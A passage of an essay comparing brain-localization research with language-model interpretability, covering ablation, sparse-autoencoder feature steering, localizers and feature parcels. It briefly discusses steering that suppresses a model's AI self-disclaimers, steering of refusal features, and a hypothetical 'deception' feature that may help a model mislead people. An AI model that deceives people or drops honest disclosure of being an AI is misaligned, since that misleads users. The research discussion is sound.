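This evidence weakens the claim that speech depends on that one area. Other work has challenged the assumption that the area is a single functional unit. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area* (2012), Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues scanned people as they read sentences and lists of invented words, with a memory question after each. Some voxels in the area were more active for sentences, which suggested that they were involved in language. Others were more active for the invented words, which are harder to remember. The team then measured both groups of voxels during arithmetic, working memory tasks and tasks that require people to resist a habitual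 response. The language voxels responded little to these tasks, while the other voxels responded to many kinds of demanding tasks. Fedorenko told MIT News that perhaps people should stop talking about "Broca's area" because it is not a functional unit.

Fedorenko and Blank (2020), in *Broca's Area Is Not a Natural Kind*, argue that one subregion of Broca's area belongs to a network specialized for language and another to a "multiple-demand" network that takes part in difficult tasks generally. They recommend that researchers restate claims about Broca's area as claims about such components. Otherwise, two laboratories can report contradictory results about "Broca's area" when they have measured different tissue. The subregions are also hard to locate, because the boundary between them differs from person to person and averaging over many brains blurs it.

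The language label still applies to a smaller area, but that area does not contain the whole capacity for language. *The Extended Language Network* (2026) used scans of 772 people to identify 17 areas that respond to language in addition to the well-established ones, ten of them beneath the cortex. Like the 2012 study, it measured activity rather than the effects of damage, so it is not yet known how many of those areas a person needs to speak or understand.

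### The fear centre

The amygdala is a small, almond-shaped structure deep in each side of the brain. Its nickname, the "fear center", is widely accepted, according to Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*. Good evidence supported the name. Animals with a damaged amygdala lose many of their normal reactions to danger, and *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* reports similar findings in a person with damage on both sides, who did not learn to react to a signal of something unpleasant and did not recognize fearful stimuli.

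Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, then gave three such patients air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three panicked. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), they gasped, their hearts raced and they tried to rip off the masks after a single breath. They said afterwards that the sensations were completely new to them. John Wemmie, one of the researchers, had expected people without an amygdala to stay calm, because he had earlier shown that in mice the amygdala detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

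Feinstein and colleagues concluded that fear and panic do not require the amygdala, and they distinguished fear of threats in the environment from fear that begins inside the body. *Subregional Shape Alterations* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help to restrain panic, because people with this damage panic more often in such tests than other people do. If so, the same structure produces fear in some circumstances and restrains it in others. Three patients are too few to settle what the amygdala does, but even one is enough to refute the claim that nobody can feel fear without it, provided the feeling really was fear. The British Psychological Society raised that doubt, but noted that one of the patients, S.M., talks about fear and anxiety appropriately in conversation.

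Joseph LeDoux, whose work on rats did much to connect the amygdala with fear, thought the word "fear" had caused confusion. From 2012 he proposed calling the circuit a defensive survival circuit and keeping "fear" for the conscious feeling. A rat will freeze when it hears a tone it has learned to associate with a shock. A researcher can see it freeze but cannot see whether it feels afraid. In people, the bodily reaction to a threat can occur without reported fear, and Feinstein and colleagues found people without an amygdala who reported fear.

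Other researchers reject the proposal. Michael Fanselow, who also studies defensive behaviour in rats, argues that fear is a brain state that produces both the behaviour and the feeling, and that separating them would make animal research much less useful for treating anxiety. He and LeDoux can agree on what happens to a rat without its amygdala but disagree about how to classify the lost reaction, which another lesion experiment would not settle. The narrower claim that learned reactions to external threats depend on the amygdala has held up well.

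### When silencing and destroying disagree

All these inferences assume that taking a part away reveals what it was doing. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) tested this assumption by disabling the same parts in two ways. They taught rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. When they injected the motor cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, the rats performed badly. But rats whose motor cortex had been destroyed performed the sequence normally when tested five to ten days later. One rat went through both procedures, and its performance suffered under the lowest dose of the drug but not after the permanent injury.

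The team found the same conflict in zebra finches, which sing a learned courtship song, and could trace its cause there. A region called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which produces the timing of the song. Five birds that lost Nif on both sides began to sing again two days later, and their songs were much the same as before. When the team silenced Nif in five other birds with the drug muscimol, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the unstructured babble of young birds. Injecting the same amount of the drug just above Nif did not have this effect.

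To see what happened during those first two days, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. The procedure worked well enough in four of eleven birds. HVC activity dropped sharply at first, and many of the early songs were badly degraded. Both the activity and the song recovered, and by the second day the song had reliably returned to its old form. Practice could not explain the recovery, because the birds in the earlier experiment had not sung in the meantime. Most likely, HVC neurons had relied on steady excitation from Nif and became easier to excite once it stopped. A computer model of HVC with this kind of adjustment recovered in a similar way.

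Silencing Nif alone would have suggested that the song was made there, while destroying it alone might have suggested that Nif had nothing to do with singing. Recovery after permanent damage is also ambiguous. According to *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity manipulations*, the animal may never have used the missing region directly, or another region may have taken over its work. Eye movements are a clear example of the second possibility. *Methods matter* reports that a monkey that loses either the frontal eye field or the superior colliculus has only passing trouble making rapid eye movements, but one that loses both has lasting trouble. A researcher who removed each region separately would find that neither was necessary.

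Artificial networks also compensate for damage. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the finches with language models in which researchers ablated attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Later components partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied with the input. The comparison is loose, because the finches' neurons adjusted over hours and days, while a language model's weights stay fixed during the experiment and later components compensate within the same calculation. So waiting for the model to recover does not help, and ablating a component that contributes a lot can have only a small effect.

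### Steering a feature

In a language model the same equation covers damage and stimulation. Recall that a sparse autoencoder gives each feature i a strength fᵢ(x) and a direction dᵢ in the model's activity x. To set the feature to a chosen value v, a researcher replaces x with

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

and lets the model carry on from there. Choosing v = 0 ablates the feature, and choosing a large v steers the model toward it. Some researchers steer more simply, by adding a fixed multiple of dᵢ at every token. Either way the alteration at that layer is exact, although its consequences in later layers are not under the researcher's control.

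In the best-known demonstration, from May 2024, Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum observed strength. Asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic briefly released a version to the public, and it brought up the bridge in conversations about almost anything. This is evidence that the feature affects what the model writes about, but the strength was far beyond anything in normal use. As with a current applied to a dog's cortex, or to the fusiform face area of a patient who then sees faces distort, the result is better evidence of what the part can do when forced than of what it ordinarily does.

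In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce such results with open tools. They used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a public set of sparse autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. Another language model had written the feature labels. Steering often worked, though less well with some features. Steering with a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" changed the model's answer about its favourite drink from a margarita to coffee, and a feature for regret and mourning made it write sadly about summer.

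| Feature label | Steering coefficient | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Tennis and related terms | 1 | Its favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis and related terms | 2 | Its favourite sport became tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | Its favourite drink became coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 and 8 | Tea came first, then coffee; grammar began to fail at 8 |
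| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | Its example of a bird changed from a hummingbird to an American robin |
| References to coffee (layer 29) | −20 | Mourners at a funeral lowered a "casket" where the unsteered model wrote "coffin" |

The last result is the most instructive because the intervention worked and helped to show that the category was wrong. The feature was active on the letters "coff", in both "coffee" and "coffin", and suppressing it removed the word "coffin". Its activity and effect were consistent with each other but not with its label. Ronge and colleagues also found three features in different layers that were all labelled "references to coffee" but had different effects when steered.

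They chose their examples by hand and generated short passages with a single random seed, so their results do not show how often steering fails. They argue that, whatever the rate, failures that a small team finds easily are already a cause for concern if an engineer is to rely on features to control a model where safety matters. This is a fair objection to using labels as controls, but we can infer little from it about the average label.

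Two other studies from 2026 are more systematic. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues studied features connected with refusing harmful requests. They increased the steering coefficient in steps up to 20 and recorded the smallest value at which refusals rose by ten percentage points over 100 prompts. In one middle layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B, 73 of 75 features produced this increase, but in a late layer only 54 of 100 did. All of these features had already passed a test of whether they affected the model's output, so a random sample would probably have done worse.

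Khan and colleagues could partly predict the force required from the directions of the features alone. Features with many close neighbours generally needed less force. They suggest that this is because steering one feature also steers its neighbours. If two directions have a cosine similarity of c, pushing along one by α also pushes along the other by about α × c. A feature may therefore be easy to steer partly because its neighbours, which have other labels, also promote refusal. The study did not measure what else changed in the model's behaviour, and its keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals, which probably inflated the coefficients.

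Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that steering a feature more strongly can change the kind of effect it has. In the small model Qwen3-1.7B, they studied a feature whose top-activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", for passages in which a chatbot says that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the feature made the disclaimers rarer, contrary to what the label would suggest, and at the highest setting they disappeared. At an intermediate setting the model answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Steering a comparable feature in Gemma 2 2B gave a cleaner result, in which a collective "we" replaced the disclaimer.

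Such switches may be uncommon. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 highest-ranked features in the Qwen model and found no other coherent case, partly because the model's writing had already deteriorated at the strengths where one might have appeared. Common checks for broken output, which look for loops and very short answers, missed much of that deterioration.

They also ran the equivalent of the two-region experiment on eye movements. Suppressing any one of three features at a given strength left the model's recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together replaced much of the content with placeholder words. To check whether the larger disturbance alone explained this, they altered the activity by the same overall amount in random directions. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 with random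 directions. The features' labels concerned philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, so nobody would expect from them that suppressing the features would disrupt a recipe for tomato soup.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a broader criticism in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that applies to these examples. Intervening on a feature often changes several behaviours at once, may affect similar inputs differently, and may have an effect that several other features can also produce. They argue that such a feature is less like a machine component and more like a direction that happens to correlate with a behaviour.

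### From a place to an operation

In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues put a version of Jackson's distinction to the test, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* Earlier researchers had used a method called causal tracing to find where a language model stores a fact:

1. Give the model a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activity as it answers "Seattle".
2. Run the sentence again with random noise added to the words "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer.
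3. Restore the original activity at one layer and measure how far the right answer comes back.

Restoring activity usually helped most in the middle layers, which seemed a good reason to edit the model's weights there to change its answer. Hase and colleagues tested this fact by fact and found almost no relation between how strong the tracing effect was at a layer and how well an edit there worked. Knowing which layer generally suited the editing method was far more useful. They could often change a fact by editing a layer where tracing had found little sign of it.

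Both measurements may be correct. Restoring activity shows that the information passes through a layer in a form that later layers can use. An edit succeeds if the model produces the new answer, and it may do this by overriding information that came from somewhere else. Researchers had used "where the fact is stored" to mean both where the information passes through and where an edit would work, and had assumed that the two places were the same.

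Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, cite this result as an example of what they argue is a common failing. Researchers find a component with a causal effect on behaviour and treat that as the explanation, without specifying the operation it performs. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues want an account at several levels: what the system computes and why, the steps it follows, and the components that carry out each step. They point to speech research, where scientists had long known which brain circuits mattered but understood them better only after someone proposed the steps that turn sound into words.

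Vilas and colleagues recommend an analysis of GPT-2 by Kevin Wang and colleagues as a good example of this. GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang's team found attention heads that detect the repeated name, others that steer attention away from it, and others that copy the remaining name into the answer. When the team ablated the copying heads, some backup heads began to copy the name instead. Ablation alone would have made the original heads look less important than they were, but the team had specified the operation those heads performed, so they could recognize it in the backup heads.

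Ronge and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from the weakness of labels. They would search less for what a feature represents and concentrate on predicting what happens when someone changes it, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without a complete account of how it works. This seems sensible for a narrow purpose. A company that wants its model to stop recommending a product, for example, can test whether steering achieves that. But a list of past effects offers little guidance in situations unlike those tested, where an account of how the feature works might help.

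An intervention can refute a label, as it did for "references to coffee", but an effect that agrees with the label can still have several causes. If a model tells fewer lies after someone suppresses a feature labelled "deception", the feature may help the model mislead people. It may instead represent the topic of deception, so that suppressing it makes the model worse at writing about liars. Suppression may also have made all the model's answers shorter and vaguer. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the supposed operation in advance and predicting what else should and should not change. A researcher could ask the altered model for an honest essay about fraud and a recipe for soup. If both are as good as before, but the model fails to bluff in a card game, the results support the claim that the feature helps the model deceive. "Deception" might still be the wrong word, since bluffing in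 a game is also a kind of role-play, so the researcher would need to check whether the model could still play an honest character.

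## Naming from activity during a task

Patients such as Leborgne and Molaison are rare, and researchers cannot deliberately damage a healthy person's brain. Since the 1980s, researchers have named many regions of the human brain by scanning healthy people as they perform a task. Positron emission tomography (PET) follows a mildly radioactive tracer in the blood, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen. Both methods work because busy tissue receives more blood. But the whole brain is active all the time, so a single scan reveals little without another to compare it with.

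### Subtraction

The logic of the comparison is older than the scanner. In 1868 the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders timed how quickly people reacted to a signal, then timed them when they also had to choose between responses, and took the difference as the time needed for choosing. In 1988 Steven Petersen and colleagues did the same with PET scans, using a ladder of tasks:

1. Look at a small cross.
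2. See or hear nouns.
3. Say each noun aloud.
4. Say a use for it, such as "eat" for "cake".

Each task was supposed to add one mental component to the task before it. The team subtracted each scan from the next and attributed the remaining activity to the added component. When they subtracted the third task's scan from the fourth's, activity remained in the left frontal lobe, and they linked that region to the meanings of words.

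This works only if the added component leaves all the others as they were, an assumption known as pure insertion. Suppose a researcher measures one region's activity in four tasks, with these invented results:

| What the person sees | Says "yes" | Says a name |
|---|---|---|
| A coloured blob | 10 | 10 (names the colour) |
| A drawing of an object | 12 | 17 (names the object) |

The region responds to objects, and it responds more when the person has to name them. Under pure insertion, naming would add the same amount of activity in both rows. Here it adds 5 in the bottom row and nothing in the top row, so the whole effect comes from an interaction between naming and recognising, (17 − 12) − (10 − 10) = 5. A researcher who used only the bottom row would miss this interaction and conclude that the region helps to find names.

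Karl Friston and colleagues ran an experiment with this design in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (1996) and found such an interaction in the left temporal lobe. The design can detect a failure of pure insertion, but it still depends on a choice of categories. Someone might object that finding the name of a colour is a different mental operation from finding the name of an object, in which case the two rows are not comparable.

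### Uttal's charge

William Uttal, an American psychologist, thought that choices of this kind undermined the whole enterprise. In *The New Phrenology* (2001) he argued that nobody can locate a mental component without first defining it, and that psychologists had never managed to define theirs. He compared the lists of components that philosophers and psychologists had drawn up over the centuries and found little agreement. A term like "attention" or "working memory" often just names performance on certain tasks, so an experimenter who subtracts one task from another may be locating a difference that corresponds to no single thing in the mind. Uttal also objected that researchers choose the threshold at which a region counts as active, and that the brain has so many feedback connections that it may not divide into separate components. He accepted that sensory and motor functions have places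 in the brain and directed his criticism at attempts to locate higher mental processes.

The philosopher William Bechtel replied in 2002 that scientists usually start with poorly defined components. They propose a rough division, look for the parts responsible, and learn from what they find where the division was wrong. He pointed to research on vision, where scientists replaced a broad capacity to see with more specific operations in different brain areas, such as the analysis of motion.

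Another answer to Uttal's charge is that it would also count against psychologists who never use a scanner, because they rely on the same terms. Uttal accepted this consequence. He was a behaviourist who thought psychology should describe behaviour and not study its hidden components.

Bechtel's reply is convincing only if researchers do revise their categories when the evidence goes against them, and that has to be checked case by case. Both men were arguing soon after researchers named a region that was later tested unusually hard.

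### The fusiform face area

In 1997 Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun scanned 15 people as they looked at photographs of faces and common objects. In 12 of them, a patch of the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain, was significantly more active for faces than for objects. People only looked at pictures in both conditions, so the result did not depend on adding a mental step to the task. But because faces differ from common objects in many other ways, the team used this comparison only to find each person's patch. They then measured the same patch in new comparisons, each with five people.

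| Comparison | Rival explanation it tested |
|---|---|
| Faces and scrambled versions of them | The patch responds to simple patterns of light and dark |
| Faces and houses | It distinguishes members of any one category |
| Faces with the hair hidden and human hands | It responds to anything human or alive |
| The same faces and hands, while watching for repeats | Faces attract more attention |

The patch was more active for faces every time, and Kanwisher's team called it the fusiform face area. Their procedure tested a description on data that hadn't been used to come up with it, as detection scoring does for a feature label.

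Isabel Gauthier proposed a different label for the area, which she thought might be for visual expertise of any kind. Most adults are experts at faces and can tell thousands of similar ones apart, but few have comparable skill with houses or hands. In 1999 Gauthier and colleagues trained people to recognise "greebles", invented creatures that share the same basic parts, and reported that the area's response to greebles grew with training. The next year they found that it responded more strongly to cars in car enthusiasts and to birds in bird-watchers.

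Defenders of the face label replied that greebles look somewhat like faces, and that even in experts the area responds much less to cars than to faces. The area may also respond more to cars in car enthusiasts because they pay more attention to them. Assaf Harel and colleagues found in 2010 that the effect of car expertise spread over much of the visual cortex and shrank when the experts had to focus on something else.

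Evidence from people with brain damage was harder to reconcile with Gauthier's label. Constantin Rezlescu and colleagues (2014) trained two people who had lost the ability to recognise faces, and both learned to recognise greebles normally. Morris Moscovitch and colleagues (1997) described a patient, C.K., with the reverse problem. He recognised upright faces normally but had great trouble with other objects, including the toy soldiers he used to collect. Together, these cases form a double dissociation, which counts strongly against a single system for all visual expertise.

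Expertise may still have some role. Using finer scans, Rankin McGugin, Gauthier and colleagues found in 2012 that people who were better at telling cars apart had stronger responses to cars within the face area itself. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face regions. Experience with faces thus seems necessary for these regions to form, even if the adult region does not serve expertise in general.

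James Haxby and colleagues raised a different objection in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (2001). They showed six people pictures from eight categories, including faces, cats, houses and shoes, and compared the patterns of activity across many voxels in one half of the data with those in the other half. In pairwise comparisons, they could identify the category a person was viewing about 96% of the time. When they left out the voxels that responded most to a category, accuracy hardly fell. So information about faces was available outside the face area, and Haxby's team argued that the brain represents faces and objects by broad, overlapping patterns of activity.

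The information can exist outside the area without the brain using it there. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which researchers could decode an object's category from large parts of the visual system, but only some of those parts predicted how people categorised what they saw. Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher also reported in 2002 that patterns within the face area did little to distinguish one kind of non-face object from another. Haxby's result is good evidence that the face area is not the only area that carries information about faces, but the name "face area" doesn't need to imply that it is.

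A voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a scan cannot show whether the individual neurons in a "face area" are selective for faces. In 2006, Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues tested this in monkeys by using fMRI to find a patch that responded more to faces than to other objects, then recording from single cells inside it. Of the cells that responded to pictures, 97% were strongly selective for faces. Some also responded weakly to round things such as apples and clocks, which suggests that the cells were responding to certain shapes typical of faces.

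Electrical stimulation provided evidence that face perception depends on face-selective sites in the brain. In 2006 Seyed-Reza Afraz and colleagues had monkeys judge whether noisy images showed faces, and stimulating these sites made the monkeys more likely to report a face. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and colleagues stimulated two face-selective spots in the fusiform gyrus of a man who had electrodes in his brain as part of his epilepsy treatment. The face of the doctor he was looking at seemed to sag and turn into someone else's. Other objects in the room changed much less, and nothing happened when the researchers only pretended to switch on the current. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues described another patient who saw parts of faces on a box and a ball while a face-selective site was stimulated.

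These results make it hard to argue that the area is only incidentally active when people look at faces, but they fit more than one account of what it represents. In *A Map of Object Space in Primate Inferotemporal Cortex* (2020), Pinglei Bao, Tsao and colleagues described a large set of pictures by the activity they produced in AlexNet, a network trained to recognise images. Much of the variation lay along two axes, one running from animate-looking to inanimate-looking objects and the other from stubby shapes to spiky ones. In monkeys, face patches responded most to stubby, animate-looking objects, body patches to spiky, animate-looking ones, and another group of patches to spiky, inanimate-looking ones. That left stubby, inanimate-looking objects without a corresponding group of patches. The team looked for patches that responded most to these objects and found them.

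If Bao's team are right, "face" is a good description of what usually activates the patch, but more general properties of shape explain where the patch is in the brain. Kasper Vinken and colleagues (2023) found that a cell's responses to objects other than faces partly predict how selective it is for faces. Human brain scans have so far given mixed results. David Coggan and Frank Tong (2023) found signs of both axes in the human visual cortex, while Elahe' Yargholi and Hans Op de Beeck (2023) found that an object's category mattered much more than whether it was stubby or spiky.

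The claims that a small brain region responds far more to faces than to other things, and that normal face perception depends on it, have held up through nearly thirty years of tests. Researchers still disagree about whether the region is specialised for faces as such or is the part of a general map of objects where faces happen to fall. The face area had an initial advantage over most regions named by subtraction because its category was a kind of picture, and experimenters could decide which pictures belonged to it without a theory of mental components.

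### Localizers in language models

A localizer is an experiment that finds a region to study by comparing two conditions. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) recommend the method for artificial networks, using the contrast between faces and objects as their example. They caution that although scans have shown parts of the prefrontal cortex to be more active when people deceive, researchers still debate whether deception depends on those parts.

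In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied to language models the same contrast that Fedorenko had used on Broca's area. The procedure has four steps.

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each, and 240 strings of 12 invented words.
2. Record the activity of every unit, meaning every single number in the output of each layer. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all.
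3. Compute for each unit how reliably its activity is higher for sentences: t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240), where m₁ and m₂ are its average activities for sentences and for invented words, and s₁² and s₂² are the variances.
4. Call the units with the highest values of t, for example the top 1%, the model's language network.

The fourth step selects 1% of the units in any model, whether or not it has anything like a language network, so evidence for a real one has to come from how the selected units respond to new material. They responded most to sentences and least to strings of invented words, with scrambled real words and grammatical nonsense in between, much like human language areas. They also responded more to ordinary language than to arithmetic and computer code, while randomly chosen units had a different profile.

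When asked to continue "The quick brown fox", a model with a random 1% of its units ablated still wrote that the fox jumped over the lazy dog. With the top 1% of language units ablated instead, one model repeated the word "fool" and others produced fragments. Across ten models and three sets of language tests, ablating as little as 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores if they were language units (an effect size of 0.8 standard deviations) and a very small drop if they were random (0.1). AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried localizers for reasoning and for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They found specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and specialised theory-of-mind units in only four.

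A comparison with random units shows that the chosen units matter more than average. It is harder to tell whether they matter specifically for language. People with damage confined to their language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a language model has to give every answer in text, so a model that can only repeat "fool" will fail almost any test.

Researchers usually ablate a unit by setting its activity to zero, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) points out that a unit's activity is seldom zero. Zeroing it can put the model in a state that did not occur in training, so a drop in performance may come from the abnormal value rather than from losing what the unit normally contributes. The risk is greatest for units with unusually large activity. If a localizer tends to pick such units, random ones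 are a poor control for them.

Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network by finding a circuit for each of several tasks. A circuit is the smallest set of connections in the model that is enough to perform a task when everything else carries activity from a different input. For example, a circuit for grammatical agreement should still make the model continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" when the rest of the model carries activity from "The key on the cabinet". They found circuits in five models for five formal tasks, which involve the form of language, such as grammar, and five tasks that also require knowledge or reasoning. If a model had one network for the form of language, the circuits for the formal tasks should have shared many connections. They shared few, about as few as they shared with the circuits for the other tasks. However, a circuit for one formal task could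 perform other formal tasks better than it could perform the tasks that require reasoning, so the circuits may have something in common that counting shared connections doesn't detect.

Whether the name of a capacity fits a set of units may depend on how narrow the capacity is. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) subtracts models' activity on ungrammatical sentences from their activity on matching grammatical ones, and finds that several kinds of grammatical agreement rely on common units. "Agreement" may therefore be a better name for units in these models than "language".

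Localizers for more complex capacities have had less success. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used twenty stories from brain research on theory of mind. In ten, a character has a false belief, and in the other ten, a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both kinds require keeping track of outdated information, but only the first concerns a mind, so subtracting activity on the photograph stories from activity on the belief stories should leave activity specific to theory of mind. For mathematics, they contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. They ablated the top 1% of units in 11 language models and, for comparison, random units and the units with the lowest activity.

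Ablating the top units did not hurt performance significantly more than both controls on any of the tests. On one set of mathematics problems, the least active units mattered most. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer did more harm than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localizer. If the team had tested only the arithmetic units, and only on stories about beliefs, they might have concluded that those units were responsible for the model's theory of mind.

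Jamaa and colleagues suspect that their stimuli were too few and too narrow, since the arithmetic localizer used only addition and subtraction. They also scored the answers that models wrote, whereas AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the probabilities of possible answers. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports more success with theory-of-mind localizers in 20 models. The researchers predicted that ablating the localized units would harm performance on both theory-of-mind tasks and pragmatic ones, such as working out what a speaker implies, and would do more harm than ablating the least active units. The localized units did generally contribute to pragmatic performance. The two studies disagree too much to establish that language models have theory-of-mind units, and their disagreement suggests that results depend heavily on the choice of stories and tests.

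The names given to units can also depend on how experimenters measure a unit's importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes a search for units specific to Chinese or English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in every model, while ablating the English units had no clearly selective effect in 12 of the 17. This difference between the languages reversed when the experimenters picked the units with another standard measure. Only the weak claim that most of the models have some structure specific to a language held up. Which language it was, and how cleanly it separated from the other, depended on the measure.

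### A cognitive map of dictionary features

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) grouped dictionary features first and named the groups afterwards, whereas a localizer starts from a mental category and looks for units that match it. They ran Google's Gemma 2 2B on many sets of questions and answers and recorded the activity of 16,384 features in each of its 26 layers. They discarded features that were rarely active or active on almost everything, then clustered the rest by how similarly they responded to the examples. This gave 270 groups, which they call parcels, a term from brain mapping. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, named and described each parcel from keywords and up to 50 of the examples that activated it most, producing names such as "Contradiction Analysis", "Geographic Retrieval" and "Legal-Moral Evaluation".

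Sun and colleagues then connected the parcels with 45 "cognitive capabilities". These categories came from AI research rather than research on human cognition, despite the project's name. The team collected 5,683 papers about language models from AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, extracted the terms the papers used for models' abilities, and merged those that overlapped. The resulting list includes familiar mental categories such as causal reasoning and judgment, but also "zero-shot learning" and "controllable generation". The team used terms from the Cognitive Atlas, a catalogue of concepts in human psychology, only later, to describe regions of the human brain and compare them with parcels.

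The strength of the link between a capability c and a parcel p is

M(c, p) = ½ z(R) + ½ z(Q),

where z puts the two quantities on a common scale. R measures how active the parcel is on test questions for that capability and how much steering it changes the model's answers to them. Q measures how similar the written descriptions of the capability and the parcel are. Half the weight therefore comes from wording. If GPT-OSS-20B had described the same parcel in different words, its links to the 45 capabilities would have changed, even though nothing in Gemma had.

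On 40 held-out sets of questions, the descriptions predicted which parcels would be most active better than descriptions based on random groups of features, on neurons or on keywords alone. Suppressing parcels strongly linked to a capability also lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did. Three people checked a sample of the parcel descriptions without knowing the expected answers. But none of these tests compared the 45 capabilities with a rival list. A researcher could sort the same parcels by subject matter or style of text and see whether that predicted their activity equally well. Without such a comparison, the results support the grouping of features and the usefulness of the descriptions much more than they support this particular set of mental categories.

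Refusal shows why a rival list might matter. When the model successfully refused a harmful request, the "Legal-Moral Evaluation" parcel was far more active than when it complied. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the activity of a control system. However, they measured activity over the model's written answer, and refusals often mention law or morality, so the content label "text about what is illegal or wrong" would also fit this difference. Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They chose parcels whose activity differed between the two kinds of answer, and raising some while suppressing others increased the refusal rate on one test from 38.3% to 98.6%. This establishes that refusal can depend on the parcels they altered, but not that any of them evaluates anything.

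In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe the capabilities as constructs tied to tasks, not as counterparts of human faculties. They note that a task that requires memory in a person may only require a model to look back at its input. There is less caution in the names of the parcels, one of which is called the "Privacy and Refusal Engine".

### From selective cells to populations

Hu and colleagues see a pattern in how neuroscientists have moved from names to explanations. Early researchers recorded from single cells and asked what each responded to. In 1972 Charles Gross and colleagues described cells in the monkey's temporal cortex with complex preferences, and some theorists proposed versions of the grandmother cell. Later researchers studied populations of cells. In 1986 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues showed that they could read the direction of a monkey's reach from many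 motor cells together, though each cell was active for a wide range of directions. Haxby's patterns also belong to this later stage of thinking.

Researchers also began to study how the activity of a population of neurons develops over time. Hu and colleagues give the example of mice that have to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in both halves of a mouse's motor cortex predicts what it will do. In 2016, Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one half, and the activity there soon returned to its earlier course. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Each half can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by cataloguing the preferences of single cells.

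According to Hu and colleagues, research on image-recognition networks has followed "a remarkably similar historical path". Researchers first found units that seemed to detect particular objects. Others then showed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network depended on it, although intervening on some interpretable units did change the network's behaviour as expected.

Hu and colleagues draw this historical comparison for image networks, and it fits language models less exactly. A dictionary feature is a direction across many neurons, so researchers who study these features have moved beyond single cells in one respect. But they usually label a feature by what activates it most, as Gross did with his cells.

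Even when a cell's name is correct, there may be more to learn about what the cell responds to, as research on faces shows. In 2017 Le Chang and Tsao described faces by 50 measurements of shape and appearance, and found that many cells in the monkey's face patches each respond in proportion to a face's position along one axis in that 50-dimensional space. A cell may respond equally to two faces that look quite different if they have the same position on its axis. Using recordings from about 200 cells, Chang and Tsao could reconstruct the face that a monkey was looking at. The name "face cells" was still accurate after the experiment, but it didn't describe the axes.

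## Inferring a mental state from activity in a named part

Once a brain region has a name, researchers use the name to interpret new experiments. If the face area becomes active while someone lies in a scanner with closed eyes, they might conclude that the person is imagining a face. This is a reverse inference, which means concluding that a mental process is taking place because a part associated with it is active. In the experiments that gave the region its name, Kanwisher's team instead knew what people were looking at and measured the activity.

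Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of such reasoning in brain imaging papers and admitted that his own were no exception. He set the argument out in three steps:

1. In this experiment, area Z was active during task A.
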